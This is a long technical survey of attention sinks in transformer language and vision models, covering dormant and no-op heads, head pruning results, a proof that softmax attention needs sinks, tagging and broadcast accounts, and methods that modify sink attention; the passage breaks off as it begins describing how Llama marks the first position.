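A model can predict what follows an ordinary character from that character alone, which the feed-forward layer already has at the current position. It needs attention to predict what follows a trigger, because that depends on the previous character, which only attention can supply.

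Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. At trigger characters, the head attended to the previous character. At all other characters, it attended mainly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. When they set the head's output to zero, the model did worse than random guessing at copying, but its other predictions were unaffected. When they removed the feed-forward layer's output instead, copying remained much better than chance, but the other predictions became almost random. They call a head "active" where it adds a lot to the residual stream and "dormant" where it adds very little.

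In a real language model, nobody knows in advance when a head has something useful to add. Guo and colleagues found a fairly clear case of a head that is useful mainly in some contexts, head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B (counting both from zero). It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but its attention is much more varied on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero substantially worsened the model's predictions on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. They report that many other heads also depend on context and say they chose this one because its condition was easy to interpret. The example is good evidence that such heads exist, but not of how common they are.

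In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. They compare the head to an if-else statement.

The rule requires no separate decision step. BOS has a score of about 2 and a preceding apostrophe has a score of about 7, so the apostrophe, when present, gets about $e^{7-2} \approx 148$ times as much weight as BOS. When there is no preceding apostrophe, BOS gets the most weight because the other tokens have lower scores.

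For BOS to serve as a default, its score must stay about the same throughout the text. Gemma represents position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, each pair at a different speed. The pair responsible for BOS's score in this head is one of the slowest, turning about 0.0002 radians per token. Over 1,000 tokens that is about 12 degrees, so the score hardly changes with distance.

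Barbero and colleagues also found that BOS had the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds little by default and a lot when its condition is met. They caution that such a sharp rule can't hold for texts of every length, because as a text grows, the small weights on all the other tokens add up and eventually dilute the weight on BOS or the apostrophe.

### How many heads can be removed

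Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues looked for inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families (*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, 2025). For every input, they scored each head, set the outputs of the heads that passed a threshold to zero and recorded the model's answer. A head could therefore be removed for one question and kept for the next.

The comparison covered six basic scores. Two used attention weights, either their average on the first token or their entropy. Two used the length of the value vectors, either at the first token or averaged over all tokens. The last two used the length of the head's output, either at the final position or averaged over all positions. Dividing each score by its average across the heads in the same layer gave six more.

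The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. On average, the researchers could remove 12.18% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. If they chose heads by their weight on the first token, they could remove only 4.61%. They found a similar gap on two other benchmarks, again in per cent of heads removed:

| Benchmark | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
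|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.61 | 12.18 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 6.90 | 14.45 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.01 | 21.38 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against first-token weight, because the last column uses the best of the other 11 scores for each model. But one score, the average output length relative to the layer, ranked first for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU and in the top three for 13. First-token weight allowed the most removals for only three models.

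Choosing which heads to remove by their attention weight on the first token works poorly, partly because some models have sinks on other tokens. The OLMo-2 models divide attention between two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B usually uses the second token as its sink. In one OLMo-2 model, 2.14% of heads could be removed when chosen by first-token weight, compared with 20.60% when chosen by the best other score.

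Attention entropy is low for a sink at any position, yet it was not the best score for any model on any of the three benchmarks, so the position of the sink can't be the whole explanation. A head that attends sharply to one useful word also has low entropy, so attention weights alone can't distinguish it from a head that is doing nothing. Attention weights also don't reveal when a head outputs very little because it spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

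First-token weight was also hard to use consistently because the threshold varied between benchmarks. To label 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. A head with 8% of its attention on the first token would not normally count as having a sink there. When they used a head's output length relative to its layer instead, the thresholds stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three benchmarks.

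Output length was measured before the model applied the matrix $W^O$, but measuring it afterward made little difference to the overall result. Across three models, an average of 8.60% of heads could be removed using lengths measured before that step, and 8.29% using lengths measured after it.

Many more heads have strong sinks than can be removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 46% of heads pass the sink threshold of 0.8 that Barbero and colleagues used, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove at most 17.11% on MMLU. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but we should expect such a gap from heads that switch on and off. The apostrophe head, for example, does almost nothing at most positions but a lot at a few, so removing it for a whole text would also remove its useful outputs. Some sinks also have values far from negligible.

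The 12% figure is specific to multiple-choice testing, which requires one pass through the model and depends only on the probabilities at the last position. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test text generation, where one wrongly removed head could degrade everything the model writes afterwards. Their best method doesn't save any computation, because it has to calculate a head's output before discarding it.

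### Why adding nothing can help

Heads that have nothing to add at most positions explain why sinks are useful to individual heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that inactive heads also benefit the model as a whole by preventing "over-mixing". Each attention layer replaces separate pieces of information with averages, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all of them approach their mean:

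$$\left\|X^{(L)} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}X^{(L)}\right\|_F < \Delta$$

Here $X^{(L)}$ is the matrix of the $n$ tokens' vectors after $L$ layers, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\Delta$ is a small number. The left-hand side is the distance between the vectors and their mean. In simplified transformers without residual connections or nonlinear steps, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, so full collapse is unlikely, but averaging can still blur distinctions between tokens.

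Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by asking how much a small change in the input vector at position $i$ can alter the final vector at position $j$. They derive an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{A}^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}}\, \bar{A}^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1} k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

A path is a sequence of positions, one for each layer, through which information can pass from $i$ to $j$. For each step, $\bar{A}$ is the sum of the attention weights of the layer's $H$ heads, plus $1/H$ if the information stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

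Suppose each layer has one head and a path moves to a new position twice, with an attention weight of 0.25 each time. The two steps contribute a factor of $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. If a sink takes 90% of the attention at each step and the other weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the factor becomes $0.025 \times 0.025 = 0.000625$, which makes the path a hundred times weaker. The residual connection still carries information that stays at its own position.

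The first position is a good place for the diverted attention because changes to later tokens can't affect its vector, so attending to it doesn't spread those changes. This holds even if the first token's value isn't close to zero, since a sink that added the same vector at every position wouldn't spread them either.

The bound is an upper limit on sensitivity, so a sink can lower it without lowering the sensitivity itself. To keep the result easy to interpret, Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed in the derivation, although changing a token changes its query and key and therefore the weights.

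A more direct test in Gemma 7B measured how far the vectors at every position and layer moved when a single word in the prompt was changed, for example from "greatest" to "best". Without the BOS token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother, with less attention concentrated on particular tokens. In a separate test with addition problems of increasing length, the tokens' vectors stayed further from their mean when BOS was present, and the difference grew with length.

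These tests include everything that the bound leaves out, but removing BOS may damage the model in other ways. Removing it greatly worsened the predictions of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always first. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, the tests partly compare a working model with a broken one. A model trained without sinks would be a fairer comparison.

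Attention becomes more concentrated after the lowest layers in many models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that a mixing score, which is lower when heads attend to fewer tokens, drops from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Sinks could cause this drop, but so could heads that attend to the current or previous token, since they also have low scores.

The bound suggests that sensitivity grows with a model's depth, its number of heads and the length of the text, so larger models and those trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction about size. At a threshold of 0.8, the sink rate is 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73.49% in the 70-billion-parameter model (80 layers) and 78.29% in the 405-billion-parameter model (126 layers). These are only three models, and they differ in more than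 depth.

The experiment on text length was better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on sequences of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer ones. All the models reached similar losses, which the researchers take as a sign that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. The result shows that a small model can do without sinks when texts are short.

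The trend may have causes other than over-mixing. In a longer sequence, the first token is on average further from the word the model is predicting, so its content is less likely to be relevant. If the first token is an ordinary word, a model then loses less by using it as the default target for attention.

### A proof that softmax attention needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one type of task, no solution without sinks is as good as one with them. Finding sinks in trained models leaves open whether those models could have learned an equally good solution without them.

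The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger at a random later position $j$. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining coordinates hold random content. The model must output the average of the vectors at positions 2 through $j$ when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

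The theorem concerns a single softmax head with any query, key, value and output matrices. The content must come from a continuous distribution with bounded density, so that it can't be concentrated on a few fixed vectors. The loss is the largest error at any position over all possible sequences, which is stricter than the average error used in ordinary training. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss level $\eta > 0$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

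$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every position } i \ne j.$$

A head that solves the task almost perfectly must put almost all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger. This result holds regardless of how the model was trained.

The proof works by contradiction. At the first position, the head can attend only to BOS and must output zero, so BOS's value must be almost zero after multiplication by the output matrix. Suppose that at some other non-trigger position the head gives a substantial share of its attention to ordinary tokens. Its output there must also be almost zero, whatever those tokens contain. Ran-Milo uses short sequences, which have too few tokens for their values to cancel out, to show that the head must map a range of different contents to almost zero.

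But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to output that content. Suppose two sequences each consist of BOS, one ordinary token and the trigger, and the ordinary tokens differ in only one content coordinate. The correct averages at the trigger then differ, but if the head maps both ordinary tokens to almost zero, its output can't properly reflect that difference. The head therefore can't solve the task, which contradicts the assumption.

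Ran-Milo then replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. A ReLU head can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructed one that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS at any non-trigger position. The proof of the theorem covers softmax and any other form of attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weight of another.

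In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax heads put nearly all their attention from positions other than the trigger on BOS. ReLU heads solved the task about as well while putting almost no attention on BOS. Guo and colleagues had seen the same contrast in Bigram-Backcopy, where a model with ReLU attention made near-optimal predictions after 200 training steps without forming a sink.

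The guarantee is weaker for deeper models. With several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem doesn't determine which layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks. The theorem for deeper models also assumes one head per layer and no feed-forward layers or residual connections, though Ran-Milo's experiments with deeper models included several heads and residual connections.

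The restriction to one head matters because two heads in the same layer can solve the task without a sink at the ordinary positions after BOS. One head always outputs the average of the tokens after BOS. The other outputs minus that average at ordinary positions, so the two cancel, and attends to BOS at the trigger, so only the first head's average is left. This solution still needs a sink at the trigger, where the single head in the theorem computes the average. In Ran-Milo's example with two layers of two heads, the trained models did not use this solution, and every head had a strong sink at the non-trigger positions.

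The theorem also depends on the content varying freely. In a simplified mathematical version of Bigram-Backcopy, Guo and colleagues found optimal solutions in which BOS doesn't need a large weight, because its value cancels the combined contribution of the other tokens. This works because they assume that each character always appears the same number of times, so that contribution is constant. In Ran-Milo's task, the content changes from one sequence to the next, so no fixed value for BOS can cancel it.

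Natural text varies too, but a language model doesn't need an output of exactly zero, because it can tolerate small errors and later layers can correct some of them. The theorem supports the no-op account only for heads that function much as the task requires, transmitting varied content in response to a trigger and outputting almost nothing the rest of the time. Ran-Milo argues that for such heads, penalizing attention to BOS while keeping softmax may only lead the model to form an equivalent sink at another position, or in another head or layer.

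## Sinks as carriers of information

Ran-Milo's theorem applies to heads that must output almost nothing at most positions, and these heads need a sink whose value vector is close to zero. Other sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and a head that puts 90% of its attention on one adds a substantial vector to the residual stream. According to a rival account, such sinks store, mark or distribute information. If so, researchers who filter sinks out of an attention map, as in the NLLB-200 study, discard part of the computation.

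A value vector with a large norm doesn't by itself show that a sink carries information about the text, because the vector may be the same for every text. In a model that starts each text with BOS, the value at the first position is always the same, because BOS can attend only to itself. As Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues point out in *BOS Summary* (2026), later tokens keep attending to a representation that contains nothing about the input. In a model without BOS, the first position can hold information about the first token but not about later tokens.

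A sink can still convey information about the text in two ways. If the sink is a full stop partway through the text, its value may depend on the preceding sentence. A sink with a fixed value may also reach only some of the tokens, which lets later layers distinguish those tokens from the rest.

### Catch, tag and release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks in the middle of a text label the tokens that attend to them. They named the mechanism after the way marine biologists track fish:

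1. **Catch.** A token in the middle of the text becomes a sink and draws most of the attention of a group of later tokens.
2. **Tag.** The head copies the sink's value to every token in the group. Their residual streams all gain the same vector, which has an unusually large entry in some coordinate.
3. **Release.** The tokens continue through the model with their own content plus the tag, and a head in a later layer can find the group by matching the tag.

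Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier accounts, including the no-op account, are right about the first token. Their proposal is about later sinks, whose positions depend on the prompt. If sinks only absorb a head's unused attention, one should be enough, so it is unclear why a model would form several.

They demonstrate the mechanism with a two-layer model whose weights they chose by hand. Its task is to average the numbers after a separator. Given 0.5, separator, 1, 2, it should output 1.5. Each token has two coordinates, one for its content and one for its tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. With $s = 20$, the calculation goes as follows.

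In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The numbers 1 and 2 each have a score of 20 with the separator and at most 5 with any number, so they give the separator almost all their attention. The value matrix removes the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, which makes the separator's value $(0, 20)$. Adding this value changes $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 19)$, $(2, -1)$ to $(2, 19)$, and the separator to $(0, 0)$. The number 0.5 comes before the separator and can attend only to itself, so it becomes $(0.5, 0)$.

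In the second layer, the last token's score with each token can be the product of their tags. This product is $19 \times 19 = 361$ for the numbers 1 and 2, and 0 for the other tokens. The head therefore gives 1 and 2 a weight of 0.5 each and averages their first coordinates to output 1.5.

The separator's value is $(0, 20)$ in every sequence, so it contains no information about the numbers. The value is useful because only the tokens after the separator receive it.

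The theorem shows that a model with these weights computes the average as $s$ grows without limit. Other weights might do so without a sink, so the theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" this mechanism. The NeurIPS conference version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), claims only that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model trains on it.

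### Tags in trained models

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same steps in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. On one prompt, a head in layer 3 had two sinks, and a different group of later tokens attended to each one. When the researchers projected the head's outputs onto the few directions in which those outputs varied most, the tokens clustered by the sink they had attended to. The residual stream at layer 17 showed a similar grouping.

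The clustering in layer 3 is almost guaranteed, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on one of two positions must produce an output close to one of two vectors. The grouping at layer 17 is more informative because it suggests that the tags persist for many layers. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the tags, but a tag can persist without any later head responding to it. Tokens in the same stretch of text also share other properties that could keep them grouped.

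To test the mechanism causally, the researchers compressed the model by 50% with three methods: OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT. OATS approximates each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which is built from a small number of directions. When the researchers removed the low-rank part from the query, key and value matrices of one layer, the sinks in the head they examined disappeared. Wanda and SparseGPT have no low-rank part, and models compressed with them lost some sinks.

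They then tested the compressed models on MMLU with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, the models performed about equally well. As the number of examples increased, the OATS model improved but the SparseGPT model did not. We would expect this if tags help a model keep the examples apart. However, the compression methods change weights throughout the model, so the lost sinks may not have caused the difference. A more convincing test would remove only the tag's direction from the residual stream and check whether later heads could still find the group.

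*Attention Sinks* also uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors, and reports that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. In the averaging model, by contrast, a tag marks only which side of the separator a number is on. A sink at the end of a statement could gather evidence from the preceding words about whether the statement is true and pass that on to later tokens. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it.

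The same paper found that the mechanism involved more heads in reasoning models and accounted for more of the variation between their token vectors. Sinks were also just as common in recent models that normalize queries and keys, a step that limits the size of attention scores.

### Sinks as reference points

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose a more general role for sinks. Attention scores depend on the angles between vectors, and the researchers argue that the sink provides the stable reference point needed to measure those angles, as an origin and axes do on a map. Su and colleagues call this family of accounts "geometric anchoring".

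Ruscio and colleagues examined 16 models and described three arrangements. Models such as Llama have a single reference token at the start, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several, and models that read in both directions, such as BERT, have one at each end. The researchers counted the reference tokens and measured how closely the sink's value aligned with the change that attention made to each token. The alignment is a cosine, so its maximum is 1:

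| Model | Proposed arrangement | Mean number of reference tokens | Alignment in first, middle and last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | One central token | 1.00 | 0.97, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Several tokens | 1.23 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Start and end | 1.60 | 0.73, 0.98, 0.93 |

Qwen2.5-7B had an average of 1.23 reference tokens, so it usually had only one, which makes the difference between Llama and Qwen smaller than one would expect from the labels.

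A head that performs a no-op can also have a high alignment. In the earlier five-token example, the sink's value has length 0.1 and the four ordinary values have length 5. The sink gets 99% of the attention, so it contributes a vector of length 0.099, while the other tokens together contribute at most 0.049. Even if the two contributions are perpendicular, the head's output has a cosine of about 0.9 with the sink's value. That output is only 0.11 long, so the head is doing almost nothing. A length measurement would help, but Ruscio and colleagues measured the length of the reference token's key, which affects how much attention the token gets, not what the head copies from it.

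They also removed sinks from the attention distributions and measured how much the distributions changed. Removing a position that has most of the weight must change the distribution a lot, whatever the position's value vector is, so this test can't distinguish a reference point from a no-op either.

Ruscio and colleagues' explanation of why the first token becomes the reference point has a further problem. Llama, like Gemma, encodes position by rotation, and they argue that the first token has a computational advantage because it gets no rotation. But causal masking sets the first token apart, and the lack of rotation does not, because the score between two tokens depends only on the difference between their rotations. Rotating every token by the same additional amount would leave all scores unchanged.

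Ruscio and colleagues examined early training checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that, long before performance levelled off, the attention structure differed from what random matrices would produce. They conclude that reference points are fundamental to how a model organizes its representations. But a default position for idle heads could form just as early, so the timing isn't evidence for one account over the other. Su and colleagues mention methods that use the fact that a sink's key changes little between texts, but a stable key is as useful for a default position as for a reference point.

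The two accounts make different predictions about the sink's value. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the distances between tokens unchanged but alters the angles. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0, but adding a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to both raises their cosine to 0.9. A shared vector could therefore influence attention in later layers, whereas a value close to zero could not. To find out whether a sink has this effect, researchers need to change its value and see what happens.

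### Telling a no-op from a broadcast

Fesser and colleagues tested two hypotheses about a head whose attention concentrates on a position $s$. If the head performs a no-op, the value at $s$ is so small that the head's output $o_i$ is close to zero. If it broadcasts, many positions attend to $s$ and each receives approximately $A_{is}v_s$, a vector large enough to matter. Both behaviors produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map.

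Once attention is concentrated on a sink, the length of the sink's value determines which of the two is happening. Fesser and colleagues bound this length for a no-op sink. Suppose a sink gets at least 99% of the attention, the output is at most 0.15 long and no value is longer than 5. The sink's value then can't be longer than $(0.15 + 0.05)/0.99 \approx 0.20$. If its value had length 5 instead, the output would be at least 4.9 long, because the remaining 1% of attention could cancel at most 0.05 of the sink's contribution.

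A broadcast also leaves a pattern across tokens. If we stack a head's outputs as the rows of a matrix $O$, we can separate the sink's contribution from the rest:

$$O = a_s v_s^{\top} + EV$$

Here $a_s$ lists the attention each position gives to the sink, $E$ contains the attention weights to all other positions, and $V$ contains the value vectors. If every position gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no row of $EV$ can be longer than $\epsilon$ times the length of the longest value vector. When $\epsilon$ is small, every row of $O$ is close to a multiple of $v_s$, so $O$ has approximately rank one.

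Fesser and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, $\|O\|_F^2/\|O\|_2^2$, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if all the rows are multiples of one vector, and 3 for three perpendicular rows of equal length. A head can also have a stable rank near 1 when all its outputs are tiny, so they classified a sink as a broadcast only if its value vector also had an ordinary length.

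The prediction concerns what the head adds to the tokens' vectors, which can themselves remain very different. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a broadcast need not cause the rank collapse that Barbero and colleagues associate with over-mixing.

### Two tasks with known answers

To check these signatures, Fesser and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that required one function or the other. Each input was a sequence of 32 random 64-dimensional vectors.

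In the no-op task, the head had to output zero for any token with a positive component along a fixed direction, and reproduce the token's own vector otherwise. For tokens that required zero output, the head learned to attend to a sink whose value shrank towards zero. The matrix that combines the query and key weights developed one dominant direction, which is consistent with the head using a single feature to decide when to attend to the sink. The sink formed fastest when about half the tokens required zero output. It also formed when the task required a reduced output rather than zero.

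For the causal tests, the researchers trained a variant in which every sequence began with the same token, which was available as a sink. For tokens that needed no update, 99.29% of attention went to this first token, compared with 1.22% for the others. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

The broadcast task required a two-layer model to find the token with the largest component along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The position of this source token varied between sequences. Both layers learned to attend to the source token, with average attention weights of 0.929 and 0.967.

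Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink's value without changing the attention weights, or blocked attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights. The table shows the model's mean squared error on the original task:

| Change at the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
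| Sink value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, setting the sink's value to zero made no difference because it was already close to zero. Giving the sink an ordinary value was very disruptive because the head then copied that value to every token that needed no update. Blocking attention to the sink also raised the error because the head had to average ordinary tokens instead.

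The broadcast results are more surprising because inserting the source value from another sequence in layer 1 hardly changed the output, even though setting the value to zero did more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2. The zeroing result alone could suggest that layer 1 carried the message.

When they did the same in layer 2, the model added the other sequence's message to every token. Its error, measured against the answer with that message, fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Substituting an ordinary token's value disturbed the output about as much but raised this error to 2.123. Layer 2 therefore carried the message. In layer 1, the value had to be typical of a source token, but it mattered little which sequence it came from.

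If setting a sink's value to zero harms the model's performance, this shows that the model depends on the value, but not that the value contains information about the input. Exchanging values between inputs is a better test of whether it does.

### The same tests in vision transformers

The pretrained models in Fesser and colleagues' study were vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, usually with an extra token for the whole image. Attention runs in both directions, so any token can gather information from the entire image.

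In the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, the extra token was the main sink in the early layers, and individual patches were the main sinks in deeper layers. Sinks were concentrated in certain heads. In the large version of DINOv2, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

A single model can use sinks both as no-ops and as broadcasts. In the giant version of DINOv2, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the baseline length, as expected of a no-op. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1, as expected of a broadcast.

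The researchers confirmed the distinction by intervening on both groups and measuring how much the final patch representations changed. The first group behaved like the sink in the no-op task. In the second, setting the sink's value to zero or blocking attention to it changed the representations substantially, so these sinks did contribute to them.

However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. The sinks' contributions were therefore largely the same across images. A constant vector added to every patch works like a bias, a fixed term that a layer adds to its output for any input. The model may depend on such a vector even though it contains no information about the current image.

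The results resemble those for layer 1 of the broadcast task, where the model needed a sink value, but the value didn't have to come from that particular sequence. A smaller, image-specific part of the contribution may still matter in some heads, but these tests give little evidence of it.

The proportions of the two mechanisms may differ in language models, where causal masking restricts what a sink can contain. Some evidence suggests that language models also have sinks with substantial values. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value across 29 layers of a Llama model, the model's predictions became steadily worse, which a constant broadcast would explain.

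*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect false statements in a model's output from scores describing the model's sinks. The paper reports that the classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, even though the scores were computed from attention maps alone. Attention to these sinks evidently varies with something related to whether the model's answer is correct, which makes it useful for prediction. This doesn't show that the sinks pass on information about the answer or cause the errors.

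### Punctuation and secondary sinks

Punctuation is a better candidate for storing information than BOS, since a full stop comes when the whole sentence is available to summarize. Newlines in code are similar. Su and colleagues cite work on code-generation models in which the two largest attention weights often add up to more than 80%, and attention is concentrated on structural tokens such as newlines.

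We would expect these patterns if punctuation stored summaries, but also if it were a convenient default target for attention. Punctuation is frequent and means little by itself, so heads lose almost nothing by attending to it. The probe results in *Attention Sinks* favour storage in at least some cases. A direct test would swap the values at corresponding full stops in two texts and check whether the model's later answers changed to match the other text. Fesser and colleagues' broadcast task shows what a positive result would look like.

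The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in long reasoning texts seem less suited to storing summaries. They form mainly in the middle layers and can disappear after a few layers, whereas the later sinks that earlier studies described form in the same layer as the BOS sink and persist. A temporary sink that appears in a particular argument might have a specific function there.

Wong and colleagues identified secondary sinks by their residual-stream vectors, which point in nearly the same direction as the vector at BOS. Qwen models rescale residual-stream vectors to a standard length before computing values, so the value depends only on direction, and a secondary sink must have almost the same value as BOS. The sink could act as another no-op or deliver the same constant vector, but its value can't summarize much of the preceding text. Several such sinks also couldn't tag different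 groups of tokens differently, because they would all supply nearly the same vector.

Small deviations from the BOS direction could still contain useful information. The search method would also have missed any sink that stored a summary in another direction, so these findings apply only to one kind of later sink.

### When less attention to sinks improves accuracy

If later sinks store information that a model needs, reducing attention to them should usually make its answers worse. Yu and colleagues tested this in Llama2-7B-chat by reducing attention to every sink after the first token. They redistributed the freed attention among non-sink tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

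Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the first token, 0.30 to a full stop, and 0.15 and 0.05 to two words. If the procedure reduces the full stop's weight to 0.12, it redistributes the remaining 0.18 to the two words, raising their weights to 0.285 and 0.095. The first token keeps its 0.50.

Yu and colleagues applied this to one head at a time, in every layer except the first two and the last, and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy improved in more than 76.8% of cases and fell in others, by as much as 0.39%. They concluded that many later sinks are harmful, and suggested that these sinks draw attention away from more meaningful words.

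Attention calibration, a method based on this procedure, first uses a small set of examples to find the heads in which reducing attention to later sinks helps. It then adjusts only those heads while the model is running, without changing the model's weights. The largest average improvement across datasets was 7.30%, for Llama-30B.

These results are evidence against the idea that most later sinks hold information the model needs to answer such questions. They are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the no-op account, under which moving attention from a sink to ordinary tokens should add irrelevant information. One possible explanation is that the procedure leaves the first token's weight unchanged, so a head that needs to do nothing can still attend mainly to that token.

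The experiment doesn't rule out that sinks store information. When one head attends less to a full stop, other heads can still copy the same information from it. Multiple-choice questions may also depend less on summaries of earlier sentences than long documents do. The heads where the change reduced accuracy may be the ones that use stored information, although a head that needs a later sink as a default place to attend could show the same loss. Measuring the values at the affected sinks would help distinguish these possibilities.

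### Putting a summary into the first token

Zhu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the first token, BOS, information to carry. Their method, BOS Summary, changes the attention mask in a single layer while the model processes the prompt, so that BOS can attend to the entire prompt, including any image. Its vector then mixes information from all the tokens. Every other layer uses normal causal masking. Later tokens attend to BOS as usual, but its value now depends on the prompt. The method requires no training and adds no parameters.

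The researchers tested it on models that process both images and text. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.62 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.26 | 78.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.96 | 68.25 |
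| Gemma-3-12B | 72.69 | 73.88 |

The gains of 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points are consistent but modest relative to the averages' standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.5 points. On M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about images, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method, OutRo, also relaxed the mask at sinks, and that this step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

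The experiment suggests that a model can tolerate, and perhaps use, a sink with input-specific content even though it wasn't trained with one. It doesn't show that BOS normally carries information about the prompt, because the researchers had to break the causal mask to put any there.

The gains may instead come from a shift in attention, as they did under attention calibration, without the models using the summary. Zhu and colleagues found that once the content of BOS depended on the prompt, BOS drew less attention and meaningful tokens in the prompt drew more. Giving BOS a summary of a different prompt would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy still improved, the content of the summary could not be the cause.

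## How a trained model builds a sink

Heads can use a sink on every text only if its key matches most of their queries regardless of what the text says. If every text starts with the same BOS token, a model could learn such a key for that token. But many models form a sink on whatever word comes first, so something inside them must mark the first position. In 2026, two groups of researchers traced how this happens, one in Llama models and one in GPT-2.

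### Marking the first position in Llama

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, first checked how much Llama's sink depends on BOS. They measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3, first over all layers and then without the lowest ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing BOS lowered the overall rate from 93.69% to 89.40%, but from the third layer upwards the rate was almost the same with BOS (95.39%) and without it (95.35%). These averages imply that about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second had a sink with BOS, and almost none did without it, so only these two layers need BOS for a sink.

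Without BOS, the sink forms in four steps:

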